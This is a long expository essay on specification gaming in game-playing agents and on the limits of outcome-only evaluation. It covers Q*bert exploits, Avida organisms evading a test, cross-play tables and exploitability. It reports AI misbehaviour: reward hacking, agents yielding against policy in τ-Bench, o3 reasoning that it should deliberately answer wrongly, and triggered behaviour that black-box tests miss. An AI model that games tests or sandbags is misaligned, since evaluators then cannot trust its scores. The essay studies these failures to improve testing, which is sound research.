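The games exploit three shortcuts that algorithms take because they can't examine every possible future:

- A greed trap offers a small reward now that rules out a bigger one later. In SisterSaviour, killing a hostage pays 2 points and rescuing one pays 1, but only a player who has rescued all three can defeat the enemies, at 14 points each.
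- A smoothness trap hides a very good route among many bad ones. DeceptiZelda has a safe, short way out and a dangerous corridor that leads to much more. An algorithm that samples a few routes through the corridor mostly sees deaths, and looks elsewhere.
- A generality trap breaks a rule that has held so far. In WaferThinMints the first nine mints pay a point each, and the tenth is fatal.

Each agent played each of 11 levels ten times. For each level, Anderson and colleagues set a threshold that an agent could reach only by avoiding the trap, and counted how often each agent reached it. No agent succeeded on every level. The counts for four agents show that success on one level is a poor guide to success on another. Butterflies and Flower both reward patience, because uncaught butterflies can multiply and flowers gain value as they grow.

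| Agent (overall rank) | DeceptiCoins, level 1 | Butterflies | Flower | WaferThinMints, no exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IceLab (1st) | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Catlinux3 (17th) | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| AtheneAI (19th) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy Search (33rd) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Small changes to a level also affected how many agents reached the threshold. In the version of WaferThinMints without an exit, 26 agents reached it at least once. With an exit that won the game immediately, only 8 did, apparently because most of the others left before eating nine mints.

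Anderson and colleagues argue that sophisticated agents are more exposed to such traps because they rely on more assumptions. The evidence is modest. Some regular competition leaders fell in the rankings, but two of them, Return42 and YoloBot, still came second and fourth. They also infer from the mint results that AtheneAI and two other agents generalise from past states, since these agents did reasonably well elsewhere but almost never survived the mints. That is plausible, but Greedy Search failed the mints too, presumably for another reason. The same score can come from different weaknesses, and telling them apart would require looking inside the agents. The paper's safer conclusion is that a game's difficulty depends partly on the agent playing it.

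In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained an actor-critic agent on versions of four of these games. The agent saw only the screen and had no forward model. They trained it five times on each level, for five million frames, and compared its scores with those of six planners.

On Flower, the agent's score rose while it was learning where the flowers were, then dropped suddenly with further training. Replays showed that the agent had found a circuit through all the flowers and become so quick at it that they had no time to grow. It had learned the value of flowers while it was slow, and collecting them faster made them worth less. The trained agent averaged 229 points, while a planner using the standard search method A* averaged 605. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some of the better planners also failed to account for flower growth and scored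 higher only because they were worse at reaching flowers.

WaferThinMints shows the difference between planners and the learner more clearly. A planner with a forward model can simulate eating the tenth mint and find that it kills the player. The learner has only its experience of eating mints, which was nearly all good, and it got the lowest average score of the seven agents. The comparison is a little unfair because the learner's training on that game had not converged.

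The oddest behaviour appeared in Invest, where a player can give points to one of three bankers and get more back later. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 game ticks. Early in training, the agent accidentally ran into all three bankers and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid the immediate losses, dropping the blue banker, then the red, then the green, and its score fell. Finally it went back to the green banker, and after each investment it ran to a far corner of the board and waited there for the points.

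Touching the corner has no effect, and an agent that stayed beside the banker could reinvest sooner. But the trip there took about as long as the payment took to arrive, so the agent had apparently linked the reward to touching the corner. All five training runs produced this behavior, some with the top corner and some with the bottom one. Bontrager and colleagues compare it to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate movements when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did. The agent still scored well, averaging 70 points, more than five of the six planners.

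It is therefore risky to assume that because one algorithm found no exploit, another won't find one in the same game with the same scoring. An algorithm that avoids immediate losses, as this one did for a while, could easily miss an exploit that begins with a loss.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

The Atari game Q\*bert contains an exploit that begins with a loss. The player hops between platforms to complete a level while enemies chase them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s, on eight Atari games, including Q\*bert.

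The method trains a single neural network with about 1.7 million weights. In each round it makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and has each copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

Two choices in the set-up allowed unusual strategies. The team let training games continue after the agent lost its first life, where some researchers end them, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. They also used the raw points, whereas reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip rewards to limit large ones. Without clipping, agents concentrated on whatever scored the most points, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. The best agent in Space Invaders hit the bonus mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible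 and then went to the place where enemies appear to collect points for each new one, although it couldn't detect when the invincibility had run out.

In Q\*bert, one agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The agent earned points for the kill, returned to the platforms, and did the same thing over and over.

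Accounts differ on why the agent could do this repeatedly without running out of lives. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it loses a life each time but scores enough points for the kill to earn an extra one. Lehman and colleagues write that, because of a known bug, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Patryk Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter co-wrote both papers, so it's hard to prefer one on authority. On the first account, the program works as written but the scoring rule gives too many points for the kill, while on the second the program itself is faulty. Checking the number of lives before and after a jump would settle the question, and anyone who wanted to remove the exploit would have to check, because the two faults need different repairs.

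In Q\*bert, another agent completed the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained points until the episode reached its time limit, finishing with close to a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best score at around 24,000. The game's counter goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Nobody seems to have known about this bug, including the original developers, although they had worked on a different version of the game.

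The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games that differed only in their opening moments, and 22 ended with a low score. The average score was 263,242, though probably none of the 30 games ended close to it. The method's other two training runs on Q\*bert, with the same settings, averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so neither agent can have used the blinking platforms. A team that had trained only those two agents would have had no reason to suspect the bug.

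### How a distant move crashed the opposition

The evolved five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents in 1997 by placing marks very far away also relied on a program fault, but in its opponents' programs. The account does not explain how the player came to make such distant moves.

The board had no edges, so the network's outputs had to be able to specify any square on it. Lehman and colleagues explain that these outputs passed through an exponential function, which let a few output units cover a huge range of coordinates. They don't give the exact encoding, but a plain exponential shows the effect. A signal of 5 into the unit gives a coordinate of $e^5 \approx 148$, and a signal of 10 gives $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. An opponent that stores the board as a square grid, with one byte per square, needs about 22 kilobytes to include the first coordinate and about 485 megabytes to include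 the second. The larger grid needed far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997, so doubling one signal was enough to turn a silly move into a winning one.

The student who designed the encoding wanted flexibility, but the encoding also provided a way to attack opponents. The other students had mostly written conventional search programs. They presumably tested them against moves that someone trying to win at tic-tac-toe would make, which land near the marks already on the board.

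### Why search finds the faults

Part of the explanation is that, as Lehman and colleagues write, exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" for evolution than achieving the outcome the designers wanted. A network has to respond sensibly to thousands of different positions to play five-in-a-row well, but it can crash its opponent with a distant mark by ignoring the board and outputting one large number.

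In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which produced a perfect score.

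The blinking platforms in Q\*bert don't fit this explanation so well. The agent had to complete a level to reach them, and in a specific sequence, according to Lehman and colleagues. Few players would call that simpler than just completing the level. The number and oddity of the attempts probably mattered more. Each round of the evolution strategy plays 798 games, and a run can include thousands of rounds. People have played Q\*bert for decades, but they play to get to the next level and have little reason to hop about aimlessly after finishing one, as a network full of random noise often does.

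In NERO, a game in which players train teams of evolving robots, the developers encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. To the developers' surprise, the robots instead evolved a wiggling movement that let them climb up and over the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. A human tester probably wouldn't have thought to try that movement, or kept it up long enough to see its effect.

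A search can find a fault in a game once and still not learn to exploit it. The method of Chrabaszcz and colleagues weights the altered copies of a network only by rank. By their formula, the best of the 798 copies contributes about 8% of the weighted average, whether it leads by one point or by a million, so a single unusually high-scoring game has limited influence. The search learns an exploit only if slightly altered copies of the network can repeat it, which may be one reason why some runs on a faulty game end without an exploit.

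Developers can make use of this ability to find faults, and Feldt's experience helped start a line of research that uses evolutionary search to test software. Repairing the faults sometimes works well. After the NERO team fixed the wall bug, the robots walked round the walls. Karl Sims had to patch his simulator after some of his swimming creatures learned to twitch small body parts so fast that errors built up in its step-by-step calculation of their motion and pushed them through the water. His later creatures moved in ways that obeyed the laws of physics.

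William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they supplied a well-tested energy model as the score. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results had very low energies and broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

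## What scores and win rates can and cannot reveal

Many of the exploits described so far were discovered only when someone watched a replay or examined a program. Sometimes the results alone could never have revealed them. For example, the "always paper" player that learned from the rock-heavy program would win, tie and lose about equally often against a program that throws rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A player that mixes its own throws evenly would get the same results. A tester who saw only those wins, ties and losses could not tell the two players apart even after a million games, although "always paper" loses every game to "always scissors" and the evenly mixed player breaks even on average against any opponent.

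The general argument has three premises:

1. A test that uses only recorded outcomes depends only on their distribution, meaning how likely each outcome is, under the conditions tested.
2. Two policies with the same distribution under those conditions therefore get the same verdict.
3. A policy that relies on an exploit and one that doesn't can have the same distribution.

Therefore, no such test can separate these two policies without new conditions or new measurements. This argument is a reconstruction, not a result from the literature, so its conclusion depends on whether its premises are true.

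"The same verdict" needs some care, because games involve chance and a test can give different verdicts on the same policy from one day to the next. What the two policies share is the probability of each verdict. Let $R$ be the set of records that a test treats as signs of an exploit, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the distributions of records that policies $A$ and $B$ produce. If $P_A = P_B$, then

$$P_A(\text{record in } R) = P_B(\text{record in } R)$$

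however the tester chooses $R$. A test that flags the always-paper player 80% of the time in the match above will also flag the even mixer 80% of the time.

### What counts as an outcome

The argument holds only if the whole distribution matches, and a win rate or an average score only summarizes that distribution. For example, the two kinds of Super Smash Bros. Melee agents reached similar average rewards, but the kind that lured its opponent over the edge took a hit each time it did so. A tester who had recorded the damage for every knockout might have noticed this pattern without watching any games.

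A tester can tell more policies apart by also recording the length of each game, the lives lost, or the score after every minute. The full record of observations and moves in a game is its trajectory, and studying it is called behaviour inspection. In rock-paper-scissors, recording the throws is enough, because a player that chooses evenly among the three throws has only a 1 in 243 chance of throwing paper five times in a row.

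The argument therefore applies to outcome measures in the narrow sense, which is how most researchers use them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument about tests of language-model agents in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Such tests typically report only whether the agent passed or failed, and they want evaluators to study the logs too, including the agent's instructions, actions and any written reasoning.

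One example from Kirgis and colleagues is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must follow a written policy while serving simulated airline customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo got about the same score on its usual measure, which estimates how likely an agent is to complete a task in all of five attempts. The researchers then had language models read the logs of 13 tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the policy, and found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results for each task might have revealed some of this difference, since an improper refund presumably fails the task, but they wouldn't have shown that the agent failed because the customer persuaded it.

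### Widening the conditions

A tester can also keep the same measurements and change the conditions, such as the opponent or the game itself. Ten games against "always scissors" are enough to tell the two rock-paper-scissors players apart, because the even mixer would lose all ten only once in about 59,000 attempts. Altered-game tests re-run a trained agent in a version of the game with one feature changed.

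It is hard to know which conditions to test. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but Lehman and colleagues recount that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, performance got worse. Repeating the original test on the same chip at the same temperature would have kept producing perfect scores without revealing these dependencies.

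Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on this problem for AI models in general. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on certain trigger inputs. A trigger comes up with probability $\varepsilon$ in each test and with probability at least $\delta$ in actual use. $L$ is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. After $m$ independent tests, any method of estimating the model's average loss in use will be wrong, on average, by at least

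$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for at least one of the two models. The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the probability that no test hits a trigger, in which case nothing in the record distinguishes the models.

The self-trained Melee agent that fell off the platform when a player crouched at the edge fits this description well. Suppose players crouch there in 1 of every 1,000 test games, one human opponent does it in every game, and it raises the agent's chance of losing by 0.8. Suppose also that a second agent is identical except that crouching doesn't affect its play. After 100 test games, any estimate of the chance of losing to this person will be off by at least 0.18 on average for one of the two agents. After 3,000 games, this lower bound falls to 0.01.

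The preprint is rough, and Srivastava corrects a later theorem halfway through its proof, but this result is short and easy to check. Srivastava also shows that choosing tests cleverly doesn't help if the triggers follow no pattern, since $m$ tests then find a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. This is a deliberate worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary trained models behave this way. Weaknesses in game players often have a pattern, so someone who knows Melee might well think of trying odd behaviour at the edge of the platform without first running thousands of random games.

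### When no condition makes a difference

The premise that an exploiting and a non-exploiting policy can have the same distribution of results is harder to defend if testers may try any condition they like. For example, a Pong player might steer by its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. It does as well as a player that follows the ball while the paddle and ball move together, and the difference matters only if they might one day move apart. If two policies got the same results under every condition anyone cares about, it would be unclear why one of them should count as an exploit.

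Kirgis and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which they call the "a win is a win" principle. It holds that an unforeseen shortcut that succeeds is a sign of capability, and that evaluators should not dictate how an agent reaches its result. They reply that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the set-up. They add that an agent that takes dangerous steps on the way to a correct result should be treated differently from one that doesn't.

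The point about prediction is convincing, but accepting it grants part of the objection, since the exploit then matters because results would differ under other conditions. The point about dangerous steps is weaker in most games, where nobody is harmed by how a player wins. It applies when the designers care about the manner of play for its own sake, as the NERO developers did when they wanted robots to walk around walls. An exploit that never changes a result can still defeat that purpose, and then only a new measurement will reveal it.

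For practical testing, this means that the argument is strongest where the tested conditions are narrow and the agent will later meet others.

### How many games a test needs

Even when two policies do have different outcome distributions, a tester needs enough games to see the difference. Suppose an agent's true win rate against some opponent is 55%, and the tester wants to show that it isn't 50%. A common standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. If games can't be drawn, the usual approximation gives

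$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

games. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% in the standard. Because the difference in win rates is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of games.

| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% |
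|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Comparing two agents takes more games than measuring one, because chance affects both win rates. If their true win rates against a shared opponent are 50% and 55%, detecting the difference takes about 1,560 games per agent.

These figures assume that the games are independent. If both players are deterministic and always start from the same position, they will play the same game every time, and 780 games will give no more information than one. A clear result also shows only that the win rate isn't 50%. An agent that wins 55% of its games by exploiting a quirk of the opponent is as likely to pass this test as one that wins 55% by playing well.

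Detecting rare exploits requires a different calculation. If an exploit occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of games, the probability of seeing it at least once in $m$ independent games is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m$. For an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 games, Srivastava's formula gives 2,996 games for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. A tester who stopped after the 780 games from the earlier calculation would have a 46% chance of missing it.

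All this assumes that the tester will recognise the exploit when it happens. That is reasonable if the exploit has an obvious effect on the score, as it did with the blinking platforms in Q\*bert. But an exploit might only turn one loss in every 1,000 games into a win. Detecting it from the win rate alone would mean telling 50.1% from 50%, which takes about 2 million games by the same formula. A tester who watched the games could expect to see the exploit within about 3,000, and might recognise it the first time it occurred.

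### Implausible results

A result that looks too good is a reason to investigate, and outcome measures are useful for finding such results cheaply. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes several cases in which researchers saw a surprising result and went looking for the cause:

| What looked wrong | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Nearly perfect aircraft landings almost at once | Forces so large that the simulator stored them as zero |
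| Many perfect scores appearing suddenly in a program-repair experiment | One program had deleted the files of correct answers, and the scoring function gave full marks when they were missing |
| A perfect score on a trail of nutrients whose end the digital organisms couldn't sense | An organism that counted its steps and stopped at the end |
| A solution to a logic problem with too few rules to work | A correct solution that relied on the order in which the computer checked the rules |

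The landings and the deleted files relied on loopholes. Lehman and colleagues class the step counter and the small logic solution as valid. The step counter's validity is debatable, because it stops after a fixed number of steps and would presumably stop too early on a longer trail.

The logic problem was a multiplexer, which Babak Hodjat used to test the computing platform EC-Star. A multiplexer takes address bits and data bits as input and must return the data bit that the address points to. *Gene Expression Programming* (Ferreira, 2001) describes an 11-input version, in which three address bits select one of eight data bits. If the address is 000, for example, the right answer is the first data bit.

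Hodjat's system evolved a solution that seemed to have too few rules. The team suspected that it was exploiting a bug in the fitness calculation, but it passed when they tested it on every possible case. They saw how it worked only when they read the code. The solution depended on the order in which the rules ran, so some conditions didn't have to be written down. For example, suppose a multiplexer has one address bit. If the first rule deals with address 0, the computer reaches the second rule only when the address is 1, so the second rule doesn't need to check the address.

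The complete test used only outcomes, and it settled whether the answers were correct because it covered every condition in which the solution might fail. Reading the code helped explain the result and exposed a possible limit, since the same rules might give wrong answers on a system that checks them in a different order.

Testing every case is rarely possible in games. Lehman and colleagues don't say how large Hodjat's multiplexer was, but the 11-input version has only $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible inputs. In Axelrod's 151-move games of the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can choose its moves in $2^{151}$ ways, or about $3 \times 10^{45}$. Axelrod could still have checked any of his evolved players completely by reading the 70 letters that specified its moves, but no one can check a neural network with 1.7 million weights by reading the weights.

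Suspiciously bad results deserve the same attention. Kirgis and colleagues looked for τ-Bench tasks on which the agents' combined success rate was below 5%, or on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Guided by these results, they had language models review the logs and then checked the tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including database errors and answers listed as correct that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the 13 agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The scores helped them choose where to look, but they had to examine the logs and tasks to determine whether the agents or the tasks were at fault.

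### Agents that respond to the test

All of these calculations assume that an agent plays the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. This may not hold if the agent can tell that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's language model o3 reasoned that a good result on physics questions would be penalised and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Its written reasoning revealed this, but from the score alone it would have seemed not to know the answers.

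A much simpler program can do something similar without any reasoning. Avida, which Charles Ofria helped develop, is a platform for experiments with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that an organism can also read numbers from its surroundings, calculate with them and output the result. In this line of research, organisms that perform useful calculations get extra processing time, which lets them copy themselves faster. Copying errors act as mutations.

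*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports that selection favours the group of related programs with the highest average copying rate, which need not contain the fastest single program. Programs that tolerate mutations well can therefore have an advantage. Ofria wanted to study this tolerance separately from copying rate, so he tried to stop copying rates from improving. According to Lehman and colleagues, his system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

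Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test measured a rate of zero. Back in the population, where the inputs differed, they copied faster than their parents. This evasion could evolve without any organism being aware of the test, because the system deleted fast mutants that copied normally on the test inputs and kept those that happened to stop.

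Fast copying was common outside the test but had a probability of zero in it, which is $\varepsilon = 0$ in Srivastava's notation. The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is then 1 for any $m$, so repeating the same test would never have helped.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the normal environment's. Randomisation had been enough in another experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection, where neural networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Because food and poison always alternated, the networks instead evolved to alternate between eating and not eating. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

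Randomisation helped Ofria but didn't solve the problem. The organisms began to perform the tasks that sped up their copying at random, only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the population.

Testing each mutant several times would have made this harder. An organism that performs the tasks half the time has only a $0.5^5$, or about 3%, chance of passing five independent tests. But one that skips them just 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five, and still gains a little speed. A single lucky pass could also help an organism greatly, because the system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of a survivor faced no further test.

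Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the population itself and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This was still an outcome measure, since he didn't have to examine how the organisms worked. But he now measured copying rates in the environment where faster copying gave organisms an advantage, so they could no longer pass the test by copying slowly elsewhere.

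## Testing the agent against other opponents

The simplest way to find out whether an agent depends on its training opponent's habits is to test it against a different opponent. Held-out opponents are opponents that played no part in training, and cross-play means matches between agents that did not train together.

Testing against only one kind of opponent can lead a tester to pick the wrong agent, because a different opponent can reverse the ranking. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* compares two agents built on the same "blueprint", a neural network that imitates human Diplomacy players. Both look one turn ahead. BRBot picks the orders that score best if the other six players follow the blueprint. SearchBot assumes that the others are also looking for good orders, and plays its part in an approximate equilibrium. Seven players share the points in each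 game, so equally good players average 14.3%. Against six copies of the blueprint, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. But a lone BRBot among six SearchBots scored 11.1%, while a lone SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%.

A cross-play table matches every agent with every other. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) made one in *VGC-Bench* for the official tournament format of Pokémon, running 100 games between each pair of 11 agents. One agent had trained by double oracle, a method that keeps a pool of earlier versions and uses an equilibrium calculation to decide how often to face each one. When all the agents used a single team of creatures, this agent lost all 100 games to a simple program that picks moves by hand-written rules of thumb and wasn't designed to exploit it.

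Finding a weakness this way takes some luck, because an opponent reveals only the weaknesses it happens to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent that never throws scissors can't expose the weakness of a player that always throws paper.

### Strangers from the same training program

An agent can do poorly even with held-out opponents that closely resemble the ones it trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents with partners that differed from their training partners only in the random numbers used in training. They ran the same training program several times, and each run produced two policies that had learned together. They matched the first player from every run with the second player from every run for 100 episodes and recorded each pair's combined reward.

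The resulting table is a joint policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other entries hold strangers. If $\bar{D}$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the average elsewhere, the proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

In the game Laser Tag, each agent sees only the part of a maze around it and earns a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can't tag each other. In Pathfind, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations.

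| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser Tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The averages for the medium map actually give a loss of 60.7%, so one of the printed figures must be slightly off.)

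The losses in Laser Tag are large, considering that the unfamiliar opponents had learned the same game from the same program. The losses also grow as the map gets larger and each agent sees a smaller share of it. Gathering and Pathfind show almost no loss, presumably because agents in those games can do well without reacting much to each other.

A high loss shows that the agents had come to rely on each other's habits, but not how. One agent may have been exploiting the other, or the two may have learned a routine that let both score. The formula also doesn't work for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the combined reward is always zero. A tester has to compare one side's results instead.

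Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss by training agents against a mixture of opponents at several levels, the lowest of which moved at random. On the large map, the loss fell to 15.0%. These agents scored slightly lower than the original agents when playing with their training partners (18.72 against 20.15), but nearly three times as high when playing with agents they hadn't trained with.

### What a single rating hides

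A cross-play table for many agents is hard to read, so researchers often condense it into one rating per agent. The Elo system, familiar from chess, predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their ratings.

Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. A's rating must be about 382 points above B's to predict the first result, and B's must be about 382 above C's to predict the second. That would put A about 764 points above C, even though C usually beats A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings settle only where every player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Each player here wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts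 a 50% win rate in every pairing when the actual rate is 90% for one player.

With a single team, three of the Pokémon agents beat one another in a cycle. The first was trained by fictitious play, in which an agent practises against all its past versions equally. The second used the same method but started from a network that imitated human players. The first agent beat the second 83–17, the second beat the double-oracle agent 83–17, and the double-oracle agent beat the first 62–38. The second agent had the highest rating of all 11, yet it lost heavily to an agent rated 51 points below it. Angliss and colleagues found that the tables of results looked less cyclic for agents trained with more teams.

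Ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool. If nine copies of rock join a pool of rock, paper and scissors, paper beats ten of its eleven opponents and its rating rises, though its play hasn't changed. Balduzzi and colleagues propose scoring agents against an equilibrium mixture of the pool instead. The ten rocks then share the weight that one rock would have had, and paper again wins as often as it loses.

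### Separating cycles from strength

Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part they can't. First, convert each win probability into log-odds, $A_{ij} = \ln\left(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\right)$, which is 0 for an even match and about 2.2 for a 90% favourite. Then average each player's row to get its rating, $r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij}$, and write

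$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}.$$

The first term is the transitive part, and $C_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. Elo can reproduce the table exactly only if $C_{ij}$ is zero for every pair. For A, B and C above, all the ratings are zero, so the whole table is cyclic.

The cyclic part can hold a lot of information. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), there is only one way to split the results into ratings and a cyclic part, and for $m$ players the cyclic part has $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ independent numbers. Eight players have 28 pairings, with one number for each. Ratings can account for 7 of those numbers, and the cyclic part accounts for the other 21.

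To keep some of this information, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player a point $(x_i, y_i)$ as well as a rating, and add $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ to the predicted log-odds. This term can represent a cycle. If A, B and C have equal ratings and are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1.59 centred on the origin, the model can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 90% probability. The researchers tested this on eight Go programs, including two variants of AlphaGo and a program called Zen that form a cycle. The percentages are win rates for the first program named.

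| Match | Actual | Elo | Elo with added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) v. AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Adding extra numbers per player was bound to improve the fit somewhat, but an ordinary rating could not have predicted all three favourites correctly.

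The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading, because it can be large when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and A beats C in only 60%. A is clearly the best and C the worst. But ratings that fit the first two results would have A beating C almost 99% of the time, so the cyclic part is 1.33 in log-odds for each pair. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games tend to be like this, transitive but not additive, and proposes a different split that doesn't force the transitive part to be an Elo score. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a counterexample, a transitive game that this other split divides into two parts, neither of them transitive. When looking for exploits, it seems safer to use the cyclic part as a pointer and then check the table for three agents that beat each other in a circle.

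### Comparing a population with its ancestors

In coevolution, a population's own ancestors are the natural opponents for a cross-play table. The tester saves each generation's champion and has the current champion play all the earlier ones. If a population cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, its sixth champion (scissors) beats the fifth and second, loses to the fourth and first, and ties with the third. These results form stripes across the full table. In a population that is improving, the current champion beats nearly all its ancestors, and beats the older ones more easily.

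Filling in the full table takes many matches, because a run of 500 generations has 124,750 pairs of champions, and each pair may need hundreds of games to give a reliable result.

A dominance tournament needs fewer games. It keeps a list of champions, and a new one joins only if it beats everyone already on the list. If a population cycles through rock, paper and scissors, rock goes on the list first and paper joins by beating it. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it stays off, and no later champion joins either. The list stops at two players, which correctly shows that progress has stopped. But it can't show which player is best, because paper, at the top, loses to scissors, which the list excluded.

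A hall of fame adds saved champions to the pool of opponents during evolution, which helps to prevent cycles. Those champions are then no longer an independent test, because selection has favoured players that beat them. A tester who wants an independent test has to keep some champions out of the pool.

All three methods use only opponents that the population produced, so, like self-play, they can miss weaknesses that only other opponents would expose. The Melee agent that lost to a crouching player could have passed any of these tests.

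### Exploitability, and why a trained exploiter gives a lower bound

Instead of hoping that some existing opponent will find a weakness, a tester can ask how badly the agent would do against the worst possible one. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the usual definition for a two-player zero-sum game. Let $v_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's average result when the two players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $v_1^*$ be the value of the game, meaning player 1's average result if both play perfectly. If $b(\pi_1)$ is the best response to $\pi_1$, player 1's shortfall is

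$$\delta_1(\pi_1) = v_1^* - v_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)).$$

Player 2's shortfall has the same form, and the exploitability of the pair is the average of the two shortfalls. The values $v_1^*$ and $v_2^*$ cancel in a zero-sum game, so we don't need to know them. Exploitability is then a best responder's average winnings when it plays each seat in turn.

Computing an exact best response requires a calculation over the entire game, which is barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points and infeasible for Go. But once the agent's policy is frozen, finding a good response to it is an ordinary learning problem, and a tester can train a second agent, an exploiter, to solve it. The best response wins at least as much as any other policy, so the exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on what the best response would win. The definition of a best response doesn't limit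 how large the gap between the two can be.

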